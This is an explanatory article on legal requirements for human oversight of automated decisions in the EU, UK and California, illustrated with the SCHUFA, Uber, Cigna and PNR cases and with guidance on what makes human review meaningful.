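# Human oversight of AI decisions and the protection of fundamental rights

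## Automated decisions, the rights at stake and the forms of human oversight

Human oversight of AI decisions means that when software scores, ranks or selects people, other people monitor it, assess its outputs and step in when it goes wrong. Many laws require such oversight, or at least some human part in the decision, when software is used in matters such as credit, jobs, welfare benefits and identity checks. European Union law sets out this requirement in the most detail, chiefly in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act of 2024, which governs AI systems and the organisations that build and use them.

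### A refused loan

A German bank refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, because of her credit score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA is a private company that estimates how likely people are to repay what they borrow. OQ asked it to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the company told her that her score was 85.96 and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not say which factors it had used or how much each counted. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, lost, and went to court. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*.

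An automated decision is a decision about a person produced by software. If the bank's computer had rejected OQ's application without anyone looking at it, that would have been a clear example. Decision support is software that gives a score or recommendation to a human who formally decides. SCHUFA's score looked like decision support because the bank made the final decision. But the CJEU held that the scoring was itself an automated decision insofar as banks gave it a determining role in granting credit, as the German court believed they did. Whether software counts as decision support therefore depends partly on how people use its output.

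Automated decisions do not have to involve AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, also covers systems that run on fixed rules in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The GDPR does not distinguish between these systems and AI either. The AI Act does, because it covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Simpler systems can also discriminate, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) warned in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that this definition could exclude some of them, such as those that use logistic regression, a statistical technique long common in credit scoring.

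The AI Act assigns duties to two main roles, the provider and the deployer. Under Article 3, a provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. When a recruitment firm licenses a tool that ranks CVs, the software company is the provider and the recruitment firm is the deployer. SCHUFA would be both, if its scoring counts as AI, because it built the system and runs it. In its examples under *Essential Services*, the European Commission treats a credit agency as the deployer of its scoring system even when a lender uses the score to decide on a loan. A bank that only receives the score may therefore have no oversight duties for the system, even though applicants deal with the bank's staff.

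### Which systems are high-risk

Most of the Act's duties, including human oversight, apply only to high-risk AI systems. When the Commission prepared the law, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, a figure it repeats in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two categories of high-risk system. The first covers AI systems that are products such as medical devices or lifts, or safety components of them, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The list has eight areas and includes recruitment, education, law enforcement, border control, public benefits and credit scoring, but not the detection of financial fraud.

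Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on the use that its provider intends and advertises. If a company presents a general-purpose chatbot as fit for everything, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of its purpose. Excluding those uses in the terms of service does not change this if the rest of the marketing encourages them. The Commission's guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

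Software that only advises can be high-risk too. One of the Commission's examples is a system that recommends to a case handler whether someone should receive unemployment benefit, how much and for how long. Another is a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud, which is high-risk because a flag can delay or suspend a payment, whatever the case handler concludes later. A tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler is not high-risk, provided that the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

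Article 6(3) of the Act, often called the filter, exempts listed uses that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, and FRA found that people working on the same system sometimes disagreed about this. FRA gives the example of language analysis software in asylum procedures, which helps officials establish where an applicant comes from. A provider might class this as preparatory work, but if the software misreads a dialect and nobody corrects the error, officials may conclude that the applicant is lying.

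### The rights at stake

The rights at stake are those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Any of them can be affected, depending on the system's purpose, and recital 48 of the AI Act names more than a dozen. The following matter most often when software helps to decide on credit, work or public support.

| Right | Charter article | How a wrong output harms it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | 21 | A reading test marks children down because they speak another language at home. |
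| Privacy and data protection | 7 and 8 | A false record of an unpaid debt stays on file and reaches every lender who asks for a score. |
| Human dignity | 1 | Officials sort a person by a label and stop looking at the individual behind it. |
| Freedom to choose an occupation and engage in work | 15 | A ranking tool puts a qualified applicant so low that no recruiter opens the application. |
| Social security and social assistance | 34 | An authority stops a benefit to which the person is entitled, and the income goes with it. |
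| Good administration | 41 | Staff cannot give the real reasons for a decision because they do not know how the system reached its output. |
| Effective remedy | 47 | The person never learns that software played a part, and so cannot challenge the error. |

The law allows some interferences with these rights if they are sufficiently justified, so an interference is not necessarily a violation. Providers and deployers can assess the risk, but only a court can settle whether a violation took place.

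Organisations that provide or deploy AI systems do not pay equal attention to all these rights. FRA interviewed providers, deployers and outside experts between summer 2024 and early 2025, and the providers and deployers thought mostly of privacy, data protection and, increasingly, bias. None of those working with recruitment systems mentioned the right to work, and none of those working with benefits systems mentioned social security, although one provider did mention lost income. The groups were small (eight respondents in public benefits), so the interviews are weak evidence of how common the gap is. Still, the person appointed to oversee a system is likely to look for the harms that the organisation has thought of, and may therefore miss a wrongly refused benefit that involves no misuse of data.

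People can easily lose their right to a remedy without anyone intending it. Two deployers of a tool that searches for information on asylum seekers' home countries told FRA that applicants are not told about its use. One of them pointed out that applicants can then argue on appeal that officials overlooked a relevant source, but cannot challenge the software.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

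The usual terms for human involvement in Europe come from ethics guidelines that an expert group set up by the Commission published in 2019. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a lawyer's commentary on the AI Act, summarises them as three models:

- **Human in the loop:** a person takes an active part in each decision, and the process cannot finish without that person.
- **Human on the loop:** the process runs by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene.
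- **Human in command:** a person decides whether, when and how to use the system at all, without necessarily following individual cases.

At a bank, a human in the loop would be a loan officer who sees the score for each application and then approves or rejects it. A human on the loop would be an officer who monitors automatic approvals and refusals and can halt any of them. The humans in command would be the managers who decide whether to use scores for mortgages. For this last model, *In Principle* gives a different example, a system that sets salary increases. The people in charge check that the overall results meet some standard of parity, but do not examine individual raises.

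People use terms like "in the loop" loosely. Computer scientists apply that one both to someone who labels training data and to a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, suggest a clearer test, which amounts to asking what happens if the human does nothing. If no output can then take effect, the human's role is constitutive, which they compare to a gate. If the output takes effect anyway, but the human could have stopped or changed it, the role is corrective, like a switch.

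An officer who must click "approve" before the bank's refusals are sent acts as a gate. If the letters instead go out at a set time unless the officer stops one, the officer acts as a switch. A well-known scale of automation from 2000 places these arrangements at adjacent levels, which suggests that the second only gives the machine a little more authority, but Baum and Laux see a difference in kind.

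On one view, human oversight requires the ability to switch a system off, but also more than that. A supervisor must be prepared for the task, able to monitor the system consciously, and able to intervene in a way that substantially reduces the risks. An officer who clicks "approve" all day does not meet any of these conditions merely by clicking. The click is a step the process needs in order to run, and it has the same effect whether or not the officer has read the file.

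One person can hold both roles, and in a small organisation may have to. Baum and Laux treat this as a design problem, because someone who has to keep a process moving is badly placed to stand back from it. They illustrate a subtler difficulty with a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, the clinician may come to recognise danger in the same way as the system, and will then tend to miss the same things. They suggest having an independent person review patterns across many decisions, or having the software show the officer where their judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

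Forms of oversight also differ in timing. A supervisor can set limits in advance on what the system may do, intervene before an output takes effect, or review logs afterwards and adjust the system. Only intervening before an output takes effect can stop a particular refusal that the system has already produced. Setting limits in advance is close to what the 2019 guidelines call being in command.

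Baum and Laux say they are proposing a set of concepts, not interpreting the AI Act, and the Act itself mixes the roles. Article 14, on human oversight, requires two people to confirm a match by a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it (with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control). This confirmation is a gate, although the Act treats it as oversight. The same article also covers systems that only make recommendations, where the supervisor and the person who decides will often be the same. The claim that oversight is always corrective therefore does not fully fit the Act. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a compulsory click shows that someone took part in the process, but that other evidence is needed to know whether that person was overseeing anything.

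### From the French law of 1978 to the AI Act

The idea that machines alone should not judge people is older than today's AI. France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 followed a public outcry over a government plan to link official files on citizens. It barred courts from basing any assessment of human behaviour on automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality. Public bodies and private firms could use such processing, but not as the only basis for a decision.

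Only the second, weaker rule spread. Article 15 of the 1995 EU Data Protection Directive required member states to give everyone a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluates personal aspects, such as creditworthiness. It allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by national law.

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, carried the rule over into Article 22. It added explicit consent as another exception, but also gave people a right to human intervention when an organisation relies on consent or a contract. It kept the word "solely", which left open how much a human must do before a decision is no longer solely automated. Baum and Laux think Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better, since a perfunctory human check could satisfy the wording of Article 22. That is a fair reading of the wording, but data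 protection authorities have long interpreted the article as requiring a human with real influence on the outcome.

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns a decision about a particular person, whereas the AI Act requires the provider to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, before it has affected anyone. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were due to apply in stages. Those for high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in products.

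The EU postponed both of those dates shortly before the first. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now apply from **2 December 2027** to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring or recruitment, and from **2 August 2028** to systems embedded in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up their authorities. The new dates still stood on 20 November 2026. They are fixed, so further delay to the standards will not move them automatically.

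A stand-alone system already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk duties only if someone significantly changes its design afterwards, so a bank could keep using an old scoring model for years without meeting them. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to such a model, whenever it was built. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, the date given in both the Commission's draft guidelines and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* give 31 December 2030 instead, which elsewhere in the Act is the deadline for parts of the EU's own large-scale IT systems.

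## When a human's part in a decision is real enough to count

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone, so an organisation can fall outside it by giving a human a part in the decision. The article's reach therefore depends on how large that part has to be. A loan officer who reads the file and sometimes disagrees with the score clearly has a part in the decision, but one who confirms a refusal every few seconds may not. The applicant gets the same letter either way, so cannot tell which kind of officer handled the case.

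### The three conditions in Article 22(1)

Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone, including by profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them about as seriously. Profiling means using software to evaluate something about a person, such as how likely they are to repay a loan. In OQ's case against the Hesse authority, the CJEU (2023) held that the rule applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

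Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as a right, but nobody has to invoke it for it to apply. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection authorities until 2018, interpreted it as a general prohibition in its guidelines on automated decisions, and the CJEU did the same. A bank can therefore break the rule even if no applicant complains.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU has interpreted the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score, but administrative law often uses a narrower meaning. In *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) had to point out to the country's tax administration that something can be a decision under Article 22 even if it is not a formal decision under Dutch law.

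A legal effect changes someone's rights or legal status. The Working Party's examples include cancelling a contract, denying housing benefit and refusing someone entry to a country. Other effects count if they are about as serious, for instance because they last a long time or shut a person out of something important. Decisions on credit, jobs, health services and university places can qualify. Most targeted advertising does not, but the Working Party thought it could if someone in financial difficulty keeps seeing adverts for high-interest loans and may borrow again as a result.

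Small burdens that add up are harder to judge. The Dutch tax administration uses software to select tax returns for manual checks. In the authority's view, neither a light routine check nor a higher chance of having a mistake found normally affects a taxpayer significantly. That changes if taxpayers selected one year are more likely to be selected the next, or if the administration shares the risk label with other public bodies. The authority gives the example of chronically ill or disabled people with low incomes and large deductions for care costs, whom the software might select year after year.

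### When the law allows software to decide alone

Article 22(2) contains three exceptions. An organisation may leave a decision entirely to software if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the person has given explicit consent.

Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must also let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, the organisation needs both one of the three exceptions and either the person's explicit consent to the use of that data or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

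For private companies, much depends on the meaning of "necessary". The Working Party wanted a narrow reading, under which automation is not necessary if a company could reach the same goal by other effective means that intrude less on privacy. But it also accepted that volume can make human involvement impractical, giving the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. The two positions are not easy to reconcile, since an employer could usually hire more people to read applications, and the Working Party did not explain when the expense of doing so makes automation necessary.

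Public bodies can seldom rely on a contract or on consent to automate decisions, so they need a law that permits it. The Netherlands has a general law that does so. But according to the Dutch authority, it leaves public bodies to devise the safeguards, which Article 22 requires the law itself to contain. The tax administration must therefore check, for each automated process, whether general administrative law protects taxpayers well enough. Where it does not, the country needs a specific law.

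### What meaningful human involvement is

The Working Party wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", even though a perfunctory check might mean, on a literal reading, that a decision is not "solely" automated. If staff routinely apply automatic profiles without any actual influence on the result, it considered the decision still solely automated. Human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and it must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

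The guidelines also give an example of a decision that Article 22 does not cover. Software produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a human reviews it and takes account of other factors before making the final decision.

Human involvement in a decision is meaningful if it could change the outcome and rests on the person's own assessment. An officer who reversed one in ten refusals at random would not meet this definition, because the reversals would not rest on any assessment. Neither would a trainee who studied every file closely but had to follow the score, because the trainee's assessment could not change the outcome.

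The researcher Ben Wagner calls arrangements that fail this test **quasi-automation**, which *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) defines as including humans as a rubber stamp in an otherwise fully automated process. One of Wagner's cases was content moderation on a large social network, where poorly paid workers had only a few seconds to decide on each post that an algorithm had flagged. Wagner concluded that they were employed partly to suggest human agency where there was very little. Testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, similarly describes someone looking over the output for three to five seconds so that the organisation can avoid rules on automated decisions. Not every hurried review has that motive, but Article 22 gives organisations a reason to add a person even if that person is of no use. The EDPS also cautions that adding a human does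 not work as a safeguard by itself.

The most detailed official guidance comes from the Dutch authority, which consulted on a draft in March 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), and published the final version that July. "Intervention" here includes what a human does before the decision, so it covers the same ground as "involvement". The authority gave its most direct explanation of when intervention is meaningful in August 2025, when it applied the final guidance to the tax administration. It wrote that human intervention is meaningful if an assessment by a human instead of the computer determines the consequences.

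The case of the tax administration (Belastingdienst) shows that the mere presence of a human proves little. The administration had more than 100 selection tools in use, the oldest from the mid-1990s. It reported human involvement for over three quarters of them and none for almost 15%, and did not know about the rest. The authority did not accept the first figure as proof of compliance. It told the administration to find out whether the involvement was meaningful and, for the other tools, whether the software was making decisions with significant effects. The administration summed up the criticism by saying that meaningful intervention was sometimes absent and that in other cases it could not yet demonstrate it.

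The authority added that a human must step in before the consequences reach the taxpayer. The chance to ask for a human afterwards does not make an otherwise unlawful decision lawful.

### Five questions and the evidence for them

The Dutch guidance consists largely of questions for organisations to ask themselves. The draft warns against using them as a checklist, since not every question suits every process. Most of the questions concern one of five topics, and an organisation's own records can help answer those on each topic.

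| | What to find out | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Could the reviewer see relevant facts that the software had missed or misread? | Screens, case files, notes of contact with the person |
| **Time** | Was there enough time to assess a case of this kind? | Time stamps, daily caseloads, targets |
| **Competence** | Did the reviewer know the subject, and broadly how the software reaches its results? | Training records, tests with sample cases |
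| **Authority** | Could the reviewer reject the output without suffering for it? | Written procedures, treatment of staff who disagreed |
| **Influence** | Did reviews change any outcomes? | Override rates, results with planted errors |

The authority uses everyday errors to show why reviewers need information. A fraud detection tool flags an unusually high amount that a human would recognise at once as a misplaced comma. Another tool draws the wrong conclusion from an address field left empty because the person's address is protected. Warehouse software marks an employee as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. A reviewer can correct such errors only with access to more than the tool's output, because a risk score of 0.5 alone gives the reviewer nothing to check.

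The authority sets no minimum time for a review, because a decision with lighter consequences may need less. It regards daily quotas as a warning sign. Time stamps can show that a review was too short for the reviewer to have read the file, such as four seconds for ten pages. A long review is weaker evidence that the reviewer read it, because they may have been waiting for a page to load.

The most basic objection to the guidance concerned reviewers' competence. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), which summarises responses to the authority's draft, some respondents thought meaningful involvement impossible when nobody can explain an algorithm in terms that people understand, as with machine learning systems that search for complex patterns. In the draft, the authority had said that such systems make involvement harder, but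 that techniques for explaining them may provide enough insight. It expects reviewers to know in outline how a tool reaches its results, and suggests using a team where one person cannot master both the subject and the software. According to the draft, an Austrian court held that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they do not adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

The clearest example on authority comes from Polish job centres, which used software to sort unemployed people into profiles. Staff had all the formal authority the law could require to correct a profile, but they rarely did. Their handbook noted that the system recorded every change, and one adviser remembered a trainer warning that the ministry would check corrections and staff would have to explain them.

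That leaves influence, which an organisation can measure but may easily misread. If reviewers reject 1 output in 1,000, they may be rubber-stamping, or the software may be very good. The draft treats the override rate as a starting point for investigation. To tell which is true, it suggests planting wrong outputs to see whether reviewers catch them, or asking reviewers to decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer. Reviewers who miss most planted errors are probably not assessing the real outputs either. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists override rates among the measures the final version asks organisations to monitor.

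### SCHUFA: a score that settles the outcome

SCHUFA argued against OQ that it only passed information to its clients, who made the actual decisions. The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which heard OQ's case, saw that accepting this argument would leave OQ without an explanation from either SCHUFA or the bank. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions, because it would not have made the decision, and the bank could not explain the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU shared this concern and, in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, saw "a risk of circumventing Article 22" if it treated the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision.

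The judgment rests on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The CJEU looked only at the score, which SCHUFA had produced automatically, and at its determining role in what the bank did next. It did not examine what bank employees did with each application. A document of the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, concludes from this that Article 22 can apply even when a human takes the final decision.

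The CJEU's judgment goes beyond the Working Party's guidelines, which concentrate on the person who signs off the decision, but loan officers still matter. If a bank's officers often lent to people with low scores after looking at their income or hearing how an old debt arose, the score would not have a determining role at that bank, and the court's reasoning would not apply. The CJEU set no percentage threshold. A score that settles the outcome in "almost all cases" has a determining role, but whether one that settled two thirds of applications would have one is open to argument.

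A high rate of agreement is also weaker evidence that officers defer to the score than it looks, because they might refuse nearly everyone with a low score after finding the same weaknesses in the file themselves. To rule that out, we would need to know what they decide without seeing the score, which the Wiesbaden court's finding does not cover. In this case, the banks did not know which factors lay behind a score, so an officer had little chance of noticing that one of them was wrong. Like the outcomes, this suggests that officers had little real part in the decision.

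The ruling left open whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. Michalsons, a South African law firm, explains that the CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorises the scoring. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates how companies use scores, not how they produce them. Others have since built on the judgment. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital marketing, reports that Austria's data protection authority found automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22 in September 2025, and that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA two months later to explain individual score calculations.

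### Uber: no human at all

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced that it had fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000. The case began in France, where the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took the lead because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a case about Uber that the French authority worked on with its Dutch counterpart. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated some drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and deactivated others, temporarily or permanently, over low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention in either kind of deactivation. It counted even the temporary deactivations as significant, because drivers cannot earn money from rides while their accounts are blocked. It also found that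 Uber had not properly informed drivers about the automated decisions.

PPC Land dates the conduct to between 2018 and 2022, while DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) dates it to between 2020 and 2022. The authority considers that Uber has since stopped.

Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". According to DutchNews, one kind of fraud Uber suspected was taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare. A reviewer who looked at the trip before the deactivation might find that a road was closed, and the driver would lose nothing. If the review came a week later, the driver would already have lost a week's income from the platform.

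Uber strongly disagrees with the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. It told reporters that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, and that it no longer permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. That last assurance leaves out temporary deactivation, to which the authority also objected. The human review Uber mentions may cover those cases, but whether it is meaningful would depend, as elsewhere, on evidence about the reviewers' information, time and authority.

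The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber, objecting to the size of the fine, said 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That is a small number for such a large fine, but it covers only one year and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud. The authority has not published a total. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover of roughly €44.5 billion in 2025, and the law allows up to 4%.

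Uber has appealed, according to PPC Land. It is also still contesting the two fines that the Dutch authority imposed on it in 2023 and 2024 for other GDPR breaches, so a final ruling on this one may not come soon. The case is less useful as a precedent for borderline reviews than its size suggests, because the authority found no human in the process and so did not have to decide how much human involvement would have been enough.

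### Cigna: doctors and 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, had doctors in its process for refusing claims. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong described the process in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, which ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published in March 2023. A system called PXDX compared the code for a test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If they did not match, a company doctor signed off on the refusal. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

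Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours in total on 300,000 patients' claims, an average of just over a second per claim. A former Cigna doctor told reporters that it took about ten seconds to submit 50 refusals at once, which suggests that doctors may not have looked at most of the claims individually.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PXDX as simple sorting technology, not AI, that checks whether doctors have submitted the right codes for common, low-cost procedures and speeds up the doctors' payment. It added that the review happens after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care.

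European law does not apply to the PXDX refusals, but they are a good test of the definition. Under Article 22, it would not matter whether PXDX is AI. Because the patient had already been treated, the question is whether an unpaid bill is a significant effect, and for an inexpensive medical test it might not be. Neither point affects whether the doctors had any real influence. Nobody can open a patient's record in 1.2 seconds, let alone weigh it, so the doctor's competence and formal authority hardly matter. If matching the codes is so simple that a doctor need not look, then the software is making the decision, even though a doctor signs it.

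Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. At that stage a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it had happened, so the ruling did not establish how the doctors had actually worked.

### The British and Californian definitions

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", a test that European authorities had developed in guidance. Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by means of profiling. This reflects the concern behind the SCHUFA judgment, but the Act does not set a limit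 on how much a decision can rely on a profile. Ministers may also make regulations specifying whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

The consequences differ more than the definition does. British organisations may now generally take significant decisions by software alone if they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old prohibition survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. The UK data protection authority's guidance on AI, written under the earlier law, sets much the same standards for reviewers as the Dutch guidance. Reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation, consider additional factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

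California's privacy agency took a different route in regulations that it finished in 2025. They apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a human must:

1. know how to interpret and use the output;
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information; and
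3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

These conditions cover information, competence and authority, and the second condition implies that the reviewer has some time. They do not require that the review ever change an outcome. An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, such as a score on which a reviewer mainly relied, but the agency dropped that part. As a result, a lender in California whose staff review each file properly could follow the score in almost every case and still fall outside the rules. In the EU, following the score that often might bring it within Article 22.

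| | EU | United Kingdom | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When software counts as deciding** | No human has a real influence, or others give an automated score a determining role | There is no meaningful human involvement | No human meets all three conditions |
| **What then follows** | A prohibition with three exceptions | Permission with safeguards, except mainly for sensitive data | Duties to give notice and access, and usually an opt-out |
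| **Decisions covered** | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | The same | Listed areas: finance, housing, education, work and health care |

Businesses in California that already use such technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The EU may move some way towards the British approach. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to EU data laws, also called the Digital Omnibus but separate from the law that postponed the AI Act's dates. The package would replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. The three existing exceptions would become the conditions, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it just as well.

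The Commission bases its argument on legal certainty. A human could, in principle, make almost any decision that software makes. If that made automation unnecessary, the exception for contracts would hardly ever apply, and an online lender would not know whether it was allowed to give instant answers. The Commission would still expect a company with several equally effective automated methods to choose the least intrusive.

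The Working Party, by contrast, reads "necessary" narrowly, so a company has to ask whether it could achieve its aim by other means, and a decision by a person is the obvious alternative. Excluding that alternative would leave little of the test, because every lender has to decide on loan applications somehow. The new wording of the opening paragraph also worries some critics, but it would probably change less, since the CJEU and the Working Party already read the present text as a prohibition with exceptions.

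The proposal was not yet law when the Dutch authority fined Uber in August 2026. According to PPC Land, the analysis would have been different if it had been. Uber could at least have argued that it had to remove fraudulent drivers to perform its contracts, and that it did not matter whether staff could have done so instead. It would still have had to tell drivers about the automated decisions and offer them a human review. Under such a law, a company would have less reason to add a token human reviewer, because it could automate openly, but a driver wrongly accused of fraud might not reach a human until after their account was blocked.

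## Why a human is expected to protect rights

Under Article 14(2) of the AI Act, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Its drafters must have expected a human to make violations less likely. This expectation is one of three claims about oversight and fairness that Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) draw from the academic literature in *Better together?*: a human can correct a system's errors and biases, can answer for harm when software cannot, and brings empathy to a decision. In their view, the Act only partly puts each into practice.

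### The protective argument

Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, failed an automated background check and could not get federal housing assistance. The check had flagged her in error, which came to light only when one person took the trouble to look into the result. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil first told the story, and Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, uses it to show why people fear being judged by machines. Those who favour human oversight hope to make such a rescue routine. Their argument runs as follows:

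1. Automated systems make errors that harm people's rights, and rules on how to design the systems do not remove all of these errors.
2. A human who examines the outputs can recognise some of the errors that remain.
3. That human has the power to correct them and the will to use it.
4. Human oversight therefore reduces violations of rights.

The first three statements are factual, and the first is the least open to doubt. Corrêa and colleagues give one reason good design is not enough. The provider decides which technical oversight measures a system needs, but the deployer knows where and on whom it will be used. A provider may test a recruitment tool thoroughly and never learn that a customer uses it in a country where many applicants have CV gaps from military service.

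Whether the second premise holds depends on the kind of error. A reviewer can spot a wrong date of birth in a file, but would struggle to notice that a credit score is five points too low. The third premise requires a reviewer both to have the power to correct a decision and to use it. An employer can grant that power in writing, but the Polish job centre staff who could correct the software's profiles rarely did so. Legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) write that humans often perform badly when they review algorithmic output, and experiments have tested how often and why.

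Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because a human can also turn right decisions into wrong ones. Suppose a lender's software gets 50 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, and a supervisor who reviews all 1,000 corrects 15 of those errors. If the supervisor also changes 2% of the 950 correct decisions, that adds 19 errors, and the lender ends up with 54 wrong decisions instead of 50. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the human removes more violations than they add.

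That is more likely if the supervisor looks only at refusals. The supervisor might then approve a loan that the applicant cannot repay, but could not refuse anyone the software had accepted.

### Five wrong matches out of six

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking details, known as passenger name records (PNR), to a passenger information unit in each member state. Before the passengers arrive, the unit's software compares their details with databases of wanted people and objects, and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. Staff then review the matches.

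The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian association, challenged Belgium's version of these rules in 2017. According to the CJEU press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the Belgian Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the CJEU, including whether the directive was valid. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive, but only after interpreting it narrowly.

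In 2018 and 2019, individual review by staff found that at least five out of six people the software identified were false matches. The CJEU did not think this made the system unsuitable for fighting crime, because the system had also identified passengers who did pose a risk. But the court held that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the human check working properly. The figure gives the second premise some support, since staff who reject most matches are plainly not approving them automatically, but it does not show how many of the matches they kept were also wrong.

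The court set out what the review must involve:

- Staff must examine every match individually, both to find false matches and to exclude discriminatory results.
- The unit may pass a match on to the police or another authority only if the review leaves a reasonable suspicion, and must hold it back if there is reason to believe that the result is discriminatory.
- Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, and the unit must set objective criteria for the review, so that practice is uniform.
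- The unit must document its processing, including the reviews.
- The authority that receives a match must give the reviewer's conclusion preference over the software's, and may not take a significant decision on the automated result alone.

Non-discrimination appears throughout this part of the judgment mainly because careful drafting of the criteria cannot guarantee it. The directive forbids criteria based on characteristics such as race, religion or health. The CJEU read that ban in the light of Article 21 of the Charter and concluded that it also covers indirect discrimination, where a neutral criterion puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. For example, a criterion such as a late booking paid for in cash mentions no ethnic group, but on some routes it might select mainly members of one. The court therefore applied the duty not to discriminate to the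 whole process, including the human review, which is the last step before a match reaches the police.

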